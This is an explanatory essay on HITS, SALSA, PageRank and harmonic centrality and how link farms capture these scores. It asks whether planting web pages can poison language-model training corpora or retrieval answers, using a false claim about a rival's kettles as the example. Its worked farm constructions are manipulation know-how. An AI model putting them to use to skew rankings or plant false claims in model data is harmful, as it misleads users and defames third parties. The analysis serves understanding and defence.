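# Link farms, HITS authority scores and the poisoning of AI training and retrieval data

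## Hubs, authorities and the path from a web page to a language model

The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg developed HITS (Hyperlink-Induced Topic Search), an algorithm for ranking web pages, in the late 1990s. It gives each page an authority score and a hub score. A page's authority score is high when pages with high hub scores link to it, and its hub score is high when it links to pages with high authority scores. Because each score depends on the other, a small group of densely interlinked pages can end up with nearly all of both, regardless of their quality. Researchers call this the tightly knit community effect, and people seeking search engine traffic learned to produce it deliberately.

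Developers now train language models on text copied from the web, and many chatbots search the web before they answer. Anyone who wants to change what a model tells its users therefore has a reason to plant pages, and possibly to make those pages look important. It is much less clear whether the old tricks with links help them influence a model.

### Why a link counted as an endorsement

The web forms a directed graph in which pages are nodes and each hyperlink is an arrow from the page that contains it to the page it opens. Link analysis uses only these arrows, not the text of the pages.

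For some searches, the words on a page don't help to rank it. Easley and Kleinberg (2010), in *Link Analysis and Web Search*, give the example of the query "Cornell". The university's home page is the obvious answer, yet it doesn't use the word more often or more prominently than thousands of other pages do. It stands out because people who write about Cornell tend to link to it. Easley and Kleinberg treat each such link as an implicit endorsement. They admit that any single link may be off topic, a criticism or a paid advertisement, but hope that these exceptions average out over many links.

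Lempel and Moran (2000), in *The stochastic approach for link-structure analysis (SALSA) and the TKC effect*, also argue that link information should be harder to manipulate than text. A page's author has complete control over its text and can stuff it with whatever words a search engine rewards, while links to the page normally come from other people.

A link is evidence of a page's authority only if somebody else made it. When one person writes both pages, the link between them adds nothing to the praise already on the page. Lempel and Moran list several kinds of link that confer little or no authority, including navigation links within a site, sponsors' links and links that two site owners have agreed to exchange. They want to filter out as many of these as possible before the analysis starts, but the link graph doesn't record who owns each page.

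### The HITS procedure

HITS runs separately for each query. A text search for the query returns some pages, called the root set. The algorithm then adds the pages that link to a root page and the pages that a root page links to. Together these make up the base set, typically a few thousand pages. Only the text search uses the words on a page, so a page that never mentions the topic can enter the base set by linking to a root page.

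Every page in the base set starts with a hub score of 1 and an authority score of 1. Then two rules alternate:

- auth(p) = the sum of hub(q) over all pages q that link to p
- hub(p) = the sum of auth(q) over all pages q that p links to

The scores grow quickly and only their relative size matters, so one divides each authority score by the sum of all authority scores, and each hub score by the sum of all hub scores.

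Easley and Kleinberg explain that two scores are needed because the best pages on a topic, such as those of competing newspapers, often do not link to each other. In a small made-up graph for the query "newspapers", a plain count of incoming links puts Yahoo! and Amazon in the top four, because pages on all sorts of topics link to them. But some of the linking pages are lists that name several of the popular newspapers. When links from those lists count for more, the less popular newspapers overtake Yahoo! and Amazon.

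A graph of five pages is enough to show the arithmetic. Page A links to C and D, B links to C, and C links to E. D and E have no outgoing links.

In the first update, C has two incoming links from pages with a hub score of 1, so its authority score is 2. D and E have one each and score 1, and nobody links to A or B, which score 0. Now the hubs: A points to C and D and gets 2 + 1 = 3, B points to C and gets 2, and C points to E and gets 1. In the second update C's authority score is 3 + 2 = 5, D's is 3 and E's is 1, which makes the hub scores 8 for A, 5 for B and 1 for C. The third update gives authority scores of 13, 8 and 1, and hub scores of 21, 13 and 1. After rescaling:

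| Update | Authority of C | Authority of D | Authority of E | Hub score of A | Hub score of B | Hub score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 2 | 56% | 33% | 11% | 57% | 36% | 7% |
| 3 | 59% | 36% | 5% | 60% | 37% | 3% |
| Limit | 62% | 38% | 0% | 62% | 38% | 0% |

D and E have one incoming link each, so their authority scores are equal after the first update. D's score then grows because its link comes from A, which is a good hub because it also links to C, the page with the highest authority score. E's link comes from C itself, but C is a poor hub, so E's raw score stays at 1 while the others grow, and its share shrinks toward zero.

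The shares always settle like this. Easley and Kleinberg add that, except in a few degenerate graphs, the shares reach the same values from any positive starting numbers. The final scores therefore depend only on the links, so anyone who can create enough links can change them.

### Link farms

The easiest way to manipulate HITS is through the hub score, because it depends only on where a page's own links go, which the page's author decides. *Web Spam Taxonomy*, by Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, describes how a spammer can fill their own pages with links to well-known, reputable sites, which makes those pages good hubs, and then link all of them to the page they want to promote.

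In the example above, this takes one extra page. Suppose the owner of a page T, which matches the query and so belongs to the root set, publishes a page F with links to C, D and T. F is the only page that links to T, and no page links to F. After the first update, F already has the highest hub score in the graph, 6 against 5 for A, because it links to the same pages as A and also to T. After the third update, T has about 20% of the total authority score, while E, whose only incoming link is from an independent and well-regarded page, has less than 1%.

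Many pages like F together make a link farm, which is a group of pages or sites under common control, built to raise the link-based score of one or more target pages. *Identifying Link Farm Spam Pages* (Wu and Davison, 2005) instead defines a link farm by its shape, as a network of sites with dense connections to each other, and ties it to the tightly knit community effect. I think control and purpose make a better definition, because F has no dense connections to anything and still raises its target's score.

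A link farm's owner can also use some pages outside the farm. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina divide web pages, from a spammer's point of view, into pages the spammer owns, pages that belong to others but accept outside contributions (such as a blog with open comments), and pages the spammer cannot modify.

Wu and Davison ran HITS on real search results for 412 queries and found that one or several link farms usually dominated the ranking. Search engines have made little use of HITS, but they do use links and still police them. Google's spam policy for Search forbids creating links mainly to manipulate rankings, and its general definition of spam now also covers attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in Search.

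### Two routes from a page to a model

Suppose someone publishes a page falsely claiming that a rival's kettles catch fire. The page can reach a language model in two ways.

One way a web page can reach a language model is through training. A model first learns from a pretraining corpus, a very large body of filtered text. Most of the text in the open corpora comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly publishes samples of the web. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus for the open model Olmo 3, and all of those in two other well-known corpora, DCLM and FineWeb.

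A crawler has to fetch the kettle page, and then the page must not be removed during cleaning. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents that process in unusual detail. The developers began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases. Software extracted the text and discarded the HTML, including the hyperlinks. Anyone who wanted to judge the documents by their links after this step would have to get the links from somewhere else.

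Next came the quality filters, the rules and classifiers used to select crawled documents for the corpus. The Olmo 3 developers dropped addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then documents that were extreme in length, full of symbols or repetition, contained common spam phrases, or were not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents. Removing exact copies cut the pool to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies and repeated passages cut it to 9.7 billion. HITS can count links from forty near-identical pages in a template-built farm as forty votes, but deduplication is designed to reduce those pages to one document.

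Finally, a classifier gave each remaining document a quality score. The developers had trained it to distinguish chat conversations, instructions and plain-language explanations from ordinary web text. The score measures how closely a document resembles the first group, not whether its claims, such as a claim that a kettle catches fire, are true. The final training mix drew on 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of the original number. The odds were considerably better for a distinct page, because much of the loss was duplicates.

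Other pipelines order the steps differently. *CuraWeb* (2026) first removes exact copies, reducing 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and then applies a URL blacklist, which leaves 39.1 billion. In both pipelines, the blacklist is the step that most clearly filters pages by source, and it can only exclude sites, not promote them. A crawled page does not always reach the corpus, a distinction that *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) also makes before searching FineWeb for planted pages.

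The other way is through search, which doesn't involve training. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds documents relevant to the user's question, and the language model uses them to write its answer. The kettle page must be in the search index, rank high enough when somebody asks about kettles, and influence the model's answer. It can start working as soon as it is indexed, whereas a page that works through training can't affect answers until the next model is released.

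Data poisoning is used broadly below to mean planting text so that a model trained on it, or given it at answer time, behaves as the attacker wants. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, limits the term in its glossary to attacks on training data and classes text planted for answer time as indirect prompt injection. The distinction helps security engineers because the two attacks need different defences, but it matters less to someone planting web pages, since the same page can reach a model either way.

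### Where authority could matter

There are four points on these routes at which a page might profit from looking important.

A web page has to be crawled to reach a language model. No crawler fetches the whole web, so its operator sets a crawl budget, which is the maximum number of pages it will fetch from one site. The operator also needs a rule for dividing the crawler's effort. A link score is a natural basis for that rule, and Common Crawl uses one.

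To reach a model through training, a page must then survive data cleaning. A developer could favour pages from well-linked sites at this stage, but *Olmo 3* describes no cleaning step that uses a link score.

To reach a language model through search, a web page has to be retrieved. A web search engine may rank pages using links as well as how closely their text matches the query. A company's private RAG system that searches a folder of its own documents may have no links to use.

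Planted text must also affect the model's answers. If a system retrieves one document that says a kettle is dangerous and three that say it is fine, it could use some measure of each source's standing to decide between them. Training has no such step, and the text either shifts the model's later answers or doesn't.

HITS is easy to capture in theory, but an adversary can't use a hub score to fool a system that never computes one. At these four points, any gain has to come from another link score that a crawler or search engine actually uses, or from by-products of a link farm, such as more pages for a crawler to find and more copies of the same claim in different words.

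## Theory: why a small dense group of pages captures HITS scores

If a system does compute HITS scores, one can calculate exactly how many pages and links it takes to capture them. When a base set contains several unconnected groups of pages, the group whose largest eigenvalue is highest gets all the authority score. That eigenvalue depends on how much the group's links overlap as well as how many there are, so a dozen pages can have a larger one than a group of 1,300.

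### Updating as multiplication

The links can be written as a table A, with one row and one column for every page in the base set. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if page i links to page j, and 0 if it doesn't. Aᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. Both HITS rules are then matrix multiplications. The authority scores are Aᵀ times the hub scores, and the hub scores are A times the authority scores. One full round of updates, from authority scores to hub scores and back, multiplies the authority scores by AᵀA.

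The entries of AᵀA are easy to read. For two different pages, the entry is the number of pages that link to both of them. For a page paired with itself, it is the number of pages that link to it. Lempel and Moran, in *SALSA* (2001), note that people who study citations have long used this table under the name of co-citation matrix. In the five-page graph above, A links to C and D, B links to C, and C links to E, so the part of AᵀA that matters is:

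| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After the first update, the scores of C, D and E were 2, 1 and 1. Multiplying these by the table gives 2×2 + 1×1 = 5 for C, 1×2 + 1×1 = 3 for D, and 1 for E, the same scores as the second update.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that keeps its proportions when the matrix multiplies it. The eigenvalue is the factor by which every number in the list changes. If C, D and E have scores of 1.618, 1 and 0, one multiplication turns these into 4.236, 2.618 and 0. Each is 2.618 times what it was, so this list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2.618. A list with 1 for E and 0 for the others is also an eigenvector, with eigenvalue 1. The third eigenvector has eigenvalue 0.382.

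Because AᵀA is symmetric, any starting scores are a weighted sum of its eigenvectors. Each round multiplies each term in the sum by its eigenvalue. After ten rounds, the term for C and D has grown about 15,000-fold, while E's has not changed. Rescaling shrinks all terms equally, so the term with the largest eigenvalue, whose eigenvector is called the principal eigenvector, comes to dominate the scores. Its proportions, 1.618 to 1 to 0, give the 62%, 38% and 0% in the last row of the earlier table.

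Kleinberg proved in *Authoritative Sources in a Hyperlinked Environment* that the authority scores converge to the principal eigenvector of AᵀA, and the hub scores to that of AAᵀ, as long as one eigenvalue is strictly larger than the rest. If two eigenvalues tie for largest, the scores converge to a mixture of their eigenvectors that depends on the starting scores. He also found that about 20 updates were enough in practice for the set of top pages to stop changing.

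Another way to see the growth is to count routes through the links. Borodin, Roberts and colleagues show in *Link Analysis Ranking* that a page's authority score is proportional to the number of routes that start from it. Each route steps back to a page that links to the current one, then forward along any of that page's links, and repeats this pair of steps once per update. In a small group where every page links to the same few pages, the routes never leave the group and the number of choices at each step stays high.

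### Thirty-six links against three thousand

Two authorities belong to the same group if some page links to both, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. No page links into two groups, so updating never passes score between them, and each group's scores grow at a rate set by its own largest eigenvalue. Lempel and Moran (2004) explain in *Rank-Stability and Rank-Similarity of Link-Based Web Ranking Algorithms* that HITS therefore gives a score of zero to every page outside the group with the largest eigenvalue, unless there is a tie.

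Suppose 1,000 independent pages about kettles each link to 3 of 300 good sources, spread evenly, so that each source has 10 incoming links. If every page starts with a hub score of 1, each source gets an authority score of 10. Each page's hub score then becomes 3×10 = 30, and at the next update each source's authority score becomes 10×30 = 300. The scores of this honest group grow by a factor of 3×10 = 30 per update, which is the group's largest eigenvalue.

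Somebody else builds a link farm of 12 pages, in which 6 hubs all link to the same 6 targets. At the first update, each target gets a score of 6, compared with 10 for an honest source. Each farm hub then gets 6×6 = 36, and at the second update each target gets 6×36 = 216. A target's score therefore grows by a factor of 36 with every update, while an honest source's grows by a factor of 30. The ratio of the target's score to the honest source's starts at 0.6 and rises by a factor of 36/30 = 1.2 with every update.

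| Update | Score of an honest source | Score of a farm target | Target relative to source | Farm's share of all authority score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 300 | 216 | 0.72 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 9,000 | 7,776 | 0.86 | 1.7% |
| 4 | 270,000 | 279,936 | 1.04 | 2.0% |
| 20 | | | 19 | 28% |
| 30 | | | 119 | 70% |
| 50 | | | 7,584 × 0.6 = 4,550 | 99% |

The farm has 36 links, compared with 3,000 honest ones, but its six targets hold the top six places from the fourth update on. After 20 updates, the number Kleinberg used, the targets have just 28% of the total score because 300 honest sources share the rest, but a searcher who looks at the top six results sees only the farm's pages.

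Counting routes explains the result. From an honest source, there are 10 ways to step back to a hub and then 3 ways to step forward, which makes 30 routes per round. From a target, there are 6 ways to step back and 6 to step forward, which makes 36. Each honest source has more incoming links than a target, but the hubs that link to it spread their other links over 300 pages.

Kleinberg describes HITS as finding "the most densely linked collection of hubs and authorities" in the base set, and the eigenvalue as the extent to which the hubs and authorities in a collection reinforce each other. A base set usually covers several topics, each with its own dense collection. His way of assembling the base set was meant to make the relevant collection the densest one, which is reasonable to expect if nobody is building dense collections on purpose.

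### What a farm costs

The eigenvalues of AᵀA are never negative, and they add up to the sum of its diagonal entries. Each diagonal entry is a page's number of incoming links, so the sum is the total number of links. A group's largest eigenvalue therefore can't exceed its number of links. The honest group has 3,000 links but a largest eigenvalue of 30, which is 1% of the maximum. The farm's largest eigenvalue reaches its maximum of 36, one for each link, because all its hubs link to exactly the same pages.

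A farm of h hubs that all link to the same t targets has an eigenvalue of h×t. It beats an honest group with eigenvalue λ if h×t is larger than λ. For a given product, the sum h + t is smallest when h and t are equal, so the smallest farm of this kind that wins has about 2√λ pages. For λ = 30 that is just under 11, but five hubs and six targets would only tie, so the farm needs 12 pages.

The owner can use fewer pages by making every page both a hub and a target. If n pages all link to each other, each has n−1 links in and n−1 links out, and the eigenvalue is (n−1)². Seven pages then give an eigenvalue of 36, but they need 42 links instead of 36, and the pattern of mutual links is easier to spot.

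A farm may need more pages on the real web than in this example, because real links are not spread so evenly. The largest eigenvalue is at least as large as any entry on the diagonal, so a single honest source with 200 incoming links raises λ to at least 200, and the farm's owner then needs at least 29 pages. But the number of pages needed grows only with the square root of λ, so it stays small. The collections that Lempel and Moran assembled for real queries never had more than three links per page after filtering. Kleinberg's base sets had between 1,000 and 5,000 pages. A base set of 5,000 pages with three links each has 15,000 links, so λ can't exceed 15,000 however the links are arranged. A farm of 245 pages is always enough to exceed that, or 124 pages if they all link to each other.

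### The tightly knit community effect

Lempel and Moran named this the tightly knit community (TKC) effect in 2000, after seeing it in real searches. In a search for "movies", pages from a single company's network took the top 30 places. Their definition also covers dense groups whose pages deal with only one aspect of the topic.

Neither the definition nor the mathematics depends on intent, so a company that puts the same block of links on all its sites builds the same structure as a spammer. The eigenvalue also doesn't measure the quality of the pages, so someone has to judge separately whether a dense group deserves a high score.

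A small dense community can capture HITS scores even when many pages link to both communities. The effect therefore doesn't depend on an artificial case like the farm above, which shares no links with the honest pages. Lempel and Moran show this with an infinite family of graphs. In the smallest graph, the large community has 16 authorities and 560 hubs, and each hub links to a different set of 3 authorities. The small community has 4 authorities and 89 hubs, and each hub links to all 4. Another 64 pages each link to one authority in each community, with one page for every possible pair.

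Each authority in the large community has 109 incoming links, against 105 for each authority in the small one. A plain count of links puts the large community first, and so does SALSA, a variant of HITS that divides each score among the links it flows through. HITS puts the small community first, and by a wide margin. Write L for the score of an authority in the large community, S for one in the small community and μ for the eigenvalue. The principal eigenvector then satisfies

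- μL = 319L + 4S
- μS = 16L + 372S

which gives μ ≈ 373.2 and makes S about 13.5 times L. The 64 connecting pages keep the large community's scores above zero without changing who wins.

Here both communities have broadly similar numbers of hubs per authority, but each hub in the small community links to every authority in it. Lempel and Moran argue that this biases HITS against broad topics, which have too many good pages for any one author to list them all.

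### One page instead of a farm

A dense group doesn't need many hubs. One page and the 300 pages it links to form a group with h = 1 and t = 300. The group's eigenvalue is 300, ten times that of the honest group in the example.

*Finding Authorities and Hubs From Link Structures on the World Wide Web* (Borodin, Roberts and colleagues, 2006) criticises HITS for letting a hub raise its score by linking to more pages. In the paper's example, one hub links to a large number of pages that almost nobody else links to, while many other hubs all link to a single different page. If the first hub links to 150 obscure pages, 100 other hubs link to the popular page, and one of those 100 hubs also links to an obscure page so that the graph is connected, the popular page gets only about 2% of the authority score of each obscure page. The first hub's many links outweigh the agreement of the 100 other hubs.

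A spammer can do better by listing good pages, as page F did in the five-page graph. Take the honest group again, and add a page F that links to all 300 sources and to a target T that no other page links to. By symmetry all the sources have the same score, x. Let y be the target's score and μ the eigenvalue. F's hub score is the sum of the scores it links to, 300x + y, and this passes to every source and to T. Each source also gets 30x through its honest hubs. So:

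- μx = 30x + 300x + y
- μy = 300x + y

The first equation gives y = (μ − 330)x. Substituting this into the second gives μ² − 331μ + 30 = 0, whose larger solution is μ ≈ 330.91. The target's score is therefore 0.91 times that of an honest source, even though the target has only one incoming link, from a page its owner made, and each source has 11.

F has this effect because it links to 300 sources, while an honest hub links to only 3, so its hub score is about 100 times as high. F also supplies about 91% of every honest source's score, so links from the other 1,000 hubs barely affect the result. The effect appears within two updates, as the target's score rises from 1/11 of a source's score after the first to 0.91 of it after the second.

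With F alone, T ranks 301st, because every source gets all that T gets and a little more. This is of limited use to a spammer who wants the top place, but the spammer can also choose which sources to leave out. If F links to 299 sources and omits a rival, the rival's score drops to about 6% of the other sources' scores, far below T's.

Two pages are enough to put T in first place. If one links to 150 of the sources and to T, and the other links to the remaining 150 and to T, then T gets score from both pages and each source gets score from only one of them. The equations become μx = 180x + y and μy = 300x + 2y, which give T 1.67 times the score of an honest source. The two pages contain 302 links in total, one more than F did.

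These constructions are easy to find because the example is symmetrical. On an irregular graph, it is harder to pick the best links. *Perron vector optimization applied to search engines* (2011) treats the choice as an optimisation problem, in which a site's owner sets the links they control to maximise some function of the HITS authority scores. To make the problem tractable, it allows links with fractional weights. Even then, there can be several local solutions, meaning sets of links that no small change improves, although a very different set might be better. A spammer who adjusts links gradually may get stuck at one of these, but any solution that beats the honest pages is good enough.

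### How far a few links can move the scores

Few farms stay entirely separate from the rest of the web. Suppose one of the six hubs in the twelve-page farm also links to one honest source. Let t be the score of each target, z the score of the source with the new link, and Z the total score of all 300 sources. Then μt = 36t + z, and adding up the equations for the sources gives μZ = 30Z + 6t + z. Together these give Z = t exactly. The honest group's share of the total rises from zero in the limit to one seventh, and the farm keeps six sevenths.

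A new link moves the scores less when the gap between the two groups' eigenvalues is wider. Here the gap is 36 − 30 = 6. If the farm has seven hubs and seven targets, its eigenvalue is 49, the gap is 19, and the same kind of link gives the honest group only about 5%.

Ng, Zheng and Jordan (2001), in *Link Analysis, Eigenvectors and Stability*, used matrix perturbation theory to turn this into a general condition. Their bound on how far the authority scores can change depends on the number of links added or deleted, the largest number of outgoing links on any page (d), and the gap between the two largest eigenvalues of AᵀA. Donato, Leonardi and Tsaparas (2006), in *Stability and Similarity of Link Analysis Ranking Algorithms*, restated it for graphs that keep growing while the number of changed links stays fixed. In these graphs, the scores hardly change as long as the gap grows faster than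 √d.

The square root comes from how a new link changes AᵀA. When a page that already links to d others adds a link to T, T becomes co-cited with all d of them, which changes the matrix by about √d. Adding a link to T in a directory that already has 100 links therefore changes the matrix by about 10. A new page whose only link goes to T changes it by 1. A new page with L links changes it by L, because every pair of pages it links to becomes co-cited.

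The scores are safe if the gap is large compared with the disturbance. Page F, with 301 links, is a disturbance of 301, but the gap in the honest group is at most 30, so the bound doesn't protect the scores from page F.

Rankings can also change when scores barely do, because pages with nearly equal scores may swap places. Lempel and Moran proved that four link changes can reverse an entire HITS ranking, even on a graph where all authorities are connected. They arrange any number of authorities in a chain, with a separate hub linking to each neighbouring pair and one more hub at each end. Two further hubs link to the first authority, so the scores fall steadily from the first authority to the last. Moving those two links to the last authority, which means deleting two links and adding two, reverses the ranking.

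The gap between the two largest eigenvalues also explains this. For a long chain, the largest is about 4.5 and the next is just below 4. The page that the two hubs link to has the highest authority score, so moving those two links changes which page ranks first. The top page has about half of the total score, and each page further along the chain has half as much as the one before.

Lempel and Moran call this a worst case. Link spammers control only a small part of the web, and a typical graph need not be as fragile as a chain. Donato and colleagues studied whether more natural graphs are safe. In their random model, every page has a hidden quality as a hub and another as an authority, and the probability that one page links to another is the first page's hub quality times the second's authority quality. They prove that HITS is stable on such graphs with high probability if the hidden qualities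 are large enough overall.

The web doesn't seem to meet that condition. The number of web pages with k incoming links falls off roughly as a power law, 1/k^2.1. The proof by Donato and colleagues needs an exponent of at least 3 if the authority qualities follow an exact power law, though an earlier version of the paper claimed that 2 was enough. They can repair the proof by adding a growing number of very popular pages, but then the distribution is no longer an exact power law. So the theory doesn't settle whether HITS is stable on a typical web graph.

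Even where the stability theorem holds, it covers only a fixed number of changed links. A farm of 12 pages eventually falls behind as the honest graph grows and its lead widens, but the farm's owner can add pages. To keep up, the farm needs a total number of pages equal to only about the square root of the honest graph's eigenvalue.

### What the attacker still needs

All of this applies only if the planted pages are in the base set. HITS doesn't score pages outside it, however densely they link to each other.

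In Kleinberg's experiments, the root set was the top 200 results of a text search. The set was then expanded with every page that a result linked to and at most 50 of the pages that linked to it. One page in the top 200 can therefore be enough to bring in the whole twelve-page farm. If that page is one of the six targets and links to the other five, those five are added through its links, and the six hubs are added because they link to it. In the one-page trick, it is enough for F to rank in the top 200, because every page F links to is then added, including T, regardless of T's own text.

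The limit of 50 hardly restricts a bigger farm. A target in the search results brings in at most 50 hubs that link to it, but it can bring in any number of others by linking to them, because the limit does not apply to pages that a search result links to.

Kleinberg deletes all links between pages with the same domain name, which removes a farm that sits on one domain. But he does this after assembling the base set, so links within a domain can still bring pages into it. Putting the hubs on one domain and the targets on another keeps all 36 links. He also suggests letting at most about four to eight pages from one domain link to any given page, though he didn't use this rule in his experiments. With a limit of four, the six hubs need two domains, and the whole farm needs three. Page F only needs to be on a different domain from T, since a limit on the number of pages doesn't affect a single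 page with many links.

The attacker must also repeat this for each query. A farm that captures the results for "kettle" has no effect on a search for "toaster" unless its pages also enter the base set for "toaster". The attacker doesn't know the honest eigenvalue exactly, but can estimate it from public links and easily add a margin of safety, because doubling the number of both hubs and targets quadruples the farm's eigenvalue.

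Narrow topics are probably the easiest to capture. Kleinberg observed that when a query is too specific, there are too few relevant pages to form a dense collection, and pages on a broader topic dominate the results. For example, a search for "WWW conferences" returned general pages about the web. If such pages can outrank the honest pages on a narrow topic without anyone intending it, a small link farm should be able to do so easily.

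A link farm can lose to another spammer's farm. If three unconnected farms with eigenvalues of 36, 49 and 64 enter the same base set, HITS gives all the authority score to the farm with 64, and the other two get none.

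## Theory: what link farms gain under other link scores

Search engines have made little use of HITS, so what a link farm gains depends on which other score a crawler or search engine computes. SALSA, PageRank and harmonic centrality don't let a small, densely linked group take all of the score, but each has its own weakness. Under SALSA, a group scores higher for containing many pages, even worthless ones. Under PageRank, a target's score grows with every page its owner adds. Under harmonic centrality, one link from a central site can raise a target's score more than tens of thousands of planted domains.

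### SALSA

SALSA models a surfer who moves between authorities. From each one, the surfer follows a random incoming link back to a hub, then a random link forward from that hub. A page's authority score is the share of time the surfer spends there in the long run. HITS counts routes, so the scores of a group with more routes per round outgrow those of other groups. In SALSA, the probabilities of all the routes from a page add up to 1, however many there are.

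Lempel and Moran proved that nobody needs to simulate this walk. Within a group of authorities connected by shared hubs, each page's score is proportional to its number of incoming links. The surfer starts at a random authority and can't leave its group, so each group's share of the total score equals its share of the authorities. A page's score is therefore

(links to the page ÷ links to its whole group) × (authorities in the group ÷ all authorities)

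For a target in the 6-by-6 farm from the previous section, this gives 6/36 × 6/306 = 1/306. For one of the 300 honest sources it gives 10/3,000 × 300/306, which is also 1/306. If the owner doubles the number of hubs, each target gets 12/72 × 6/306, which is still 1/306, so linking the farm more densely does not raise a target's score.

The one-page trick fails too. If page F links to all 300 sources and to T, T has one incoming link and each source has 11, so T's score is 1/11 of a source's score, compared with 0.91 under HITS.

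The farm can raise T's score by using fewer links. If five of the six farm hubs drop all their links except the one to T, while the sixth still links to all six targets, the farm has 11 links instead of 36, and six of them point to T. T's score is then 6/11 × 6/306, or 3.3 times that of an honest source. The other five targets are decoys that serve only to enlarge the group.

Decoys are easy to add, because one page can link to a thousand of them. With 1,000 authorities in the farm and 300 honest ones, the farm holds 77% of the total score, and the owner can shift much of it to T by adding pages that link only to T. Lempel and Moran don't claim that weighting groups by size is the best choice, and they recommend removing very small groups. That would remove the 6-by-6 farm but not one with a thousand decoys.

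### PageRank

PageRank's surfer follows links only forward. At each step, the surfer follows a random link on the current page with probability α, usually 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a page chosen at random from all N pages. A page's score is the share of time the surfer spends on it. Each page gets (1−α)/N from the jumps. Each page that links to it adds α times the linking page's score, divided by the linking page's number of outgoing links.

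The jumps give every new page a small score for nothing, and a link farm collects these scores. Suppose k supporting pages each link only to a target T, and T links back to all of them. Write s for the score of a supporter and t for that of the target. Then:

- s = (1−α)/N + αt/k
- t = (1−α)/N + αks

Substituting the first equation into the second gives t(1−α²) = (1−α)(1+αk)/N, and dividing by 1−α² gives

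t = (1+αk) / ((1+α)N)

For α = 0.85 and k = 1,000, t is 460/N. If every page on the web has at least one outgoing link, the average score is 1/N, so the target's score is 460 times the average. Without the links back, it would be 128 times, because the surfer would leave the farm after each visit to T.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, proved that no other arrangement of k supporters gives the target T a higher score, although T gets the same score if it links back to only some of them. For the highest score, the supporters must not link to each other or to anything outside the farm. If T links back to all of them, a crawler that finds T can also find the rest of the farm.

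Under PageRank, if the pages in a group all link to each other and to nothing else, and no outside page links to them, each scores exactly 1/N, where N is the total number of pages, whatever the group's size. A farm without links from outside can't hold a larger share of the total score than its share of all pages. Twelve pages can take nearly all the HITS score in a base set of thousands, but under PageRank twelve pages without outside links get at most 12/N between them, and their owner can only decide how to divide it.

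Even the best single farm leaves over half of its score with the supporters, where it is of no use to the owner. With 1,000 supporters, the target has 460 times the average page's score, and the supporters together have 541 times the average. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina show that two owners can recover most of the supporters' share by linking their targets to each other and removing the targets' links back to the supporters. If each owner has 1,000 supporters, each target's score rises from 460 to 851 times the average.

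Larger alliances can be less fair. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina calculated the scores for ten farms with 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 10,000 supporters. When every target linked to every other target, all ten farms gained, and the smallest gained the most. When the targets formed a ring, each linking to the next, the largest farm's target scored lower than it would have alone, so its owner would do better to leave, or to stay only in return for payment from the others.

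A link from outside the farm can replace many supporting pages. If an outside page has a score of 1,000/N and 50 outgoing links, one of which goes to T, it passes 20/N to T before the factor α is applied. Under the formula in *Link Spam Alliances*, this link is worth 20/(1−α) supporting pages, or about 133 when α = 0.85.

Efficient link farms are also easy to spot. The targets of an alliance hold about 1/(1−α), or 6.7, times as much score as they receive from other pages, and a search engine can look for this ratio. But a circle of bloggers who often link to each other can look the same. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe another test that recomputes PageRank with jumps only to pages known to be honest. A farm's target then loses most of its score, because its supporters no longer receive any score to pass on. On the search engine AltaVista's index of August 2003, the test flagged 25,000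 of 31 million sites, and about 95% of the flagged sites were the targets of very large farms.

### Harmonic centrality

Harmonic centrality scores a site by its distance from every other site. Each other site adds 1/d to the score, where d is the smallest number of links needed to get from that site to the target. A site that can't reach the target adds nothing. If three sites link to a target and ten others can reach it in two steps, its score is 3 + 10/2 = 8.

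Each planted domain can therefore add at most 1, and it adds the full 1 only if it links directly to the target. Links between the planted domains don't help. A farm of 70,000 domains adds at most 70,000.

Suppose instead that the target has no farm and no other site can reach it. It then gets one link from a site that 50 million domains can reach in four steps. Those domains can now reach the target in five steps, which adds 50,000,000/5 = 10 million to its score, over 140 times as much as the farm adds.

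These numbers are illustrative, and 50 million is a little too high for recent data. Common Crawl's domain graph for May to July 2026 has 118.0 million domains, but 74.5 million have no outgoing links and can't reach any other domain, so no domain can have a harmonic centrality above 43.5 million. The largest set in which every domain can reach every other has 30.0 million members. If all of them reach the linking site in four steps, that site's link adds 6 million, still about 86 times the farm's contribution.

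Most established sites are already reachable, so they gain less. If a new link cuts the distance to such a site from six steps to five for 50 million domains, it adds 50 million × (1/5 − 1/6), or about 1.7 million, to the site's harmonic centrality. Even that may move the site far in the ranking. *CC rank checker*, an individual's index of Common Crawl's published ranks, lists the biggest movers by harmonic centrality between September and October 2026. Six of the top ten gainers rose from below 57,000th place to between 1,297th and 1,596th. Several of the biggest losers fell from around 1,700th place to around 96,000th. These similar jumps could come from a few links on very central sites entering or leaving the data, but the ranks alone can't show this, and each release covers a different set of crawls.

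Harmonic centrality has another weakness, which PageRank doesn't share. One good link can raise the scores of a whole farm, because harmonic centrality depends on distance, which isn't divided among a page's outgoing links as PageRank is. Suppose the target whose score rose by 10 million now links to all 70,000 domains of a farm. The 50 million domains can then reach each farm domain in six steps, so each farm domain's score rises by about 8.3 million.

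Common Crawl describes harmonic centrality as harder to game than PageRank, which it calls susceptible to link farming. This is correct for a farm with no outside links. With 70,000 supporters, the PageRank formula gives the farm's target about 32,000 times the average score. Under harmonic centrality, the same farm adds less than 1% of what one excellent link can add to the target's score. Whether harmonic centrality is harder to game is much less clear when an attacker can buy or plant a link on a central site.

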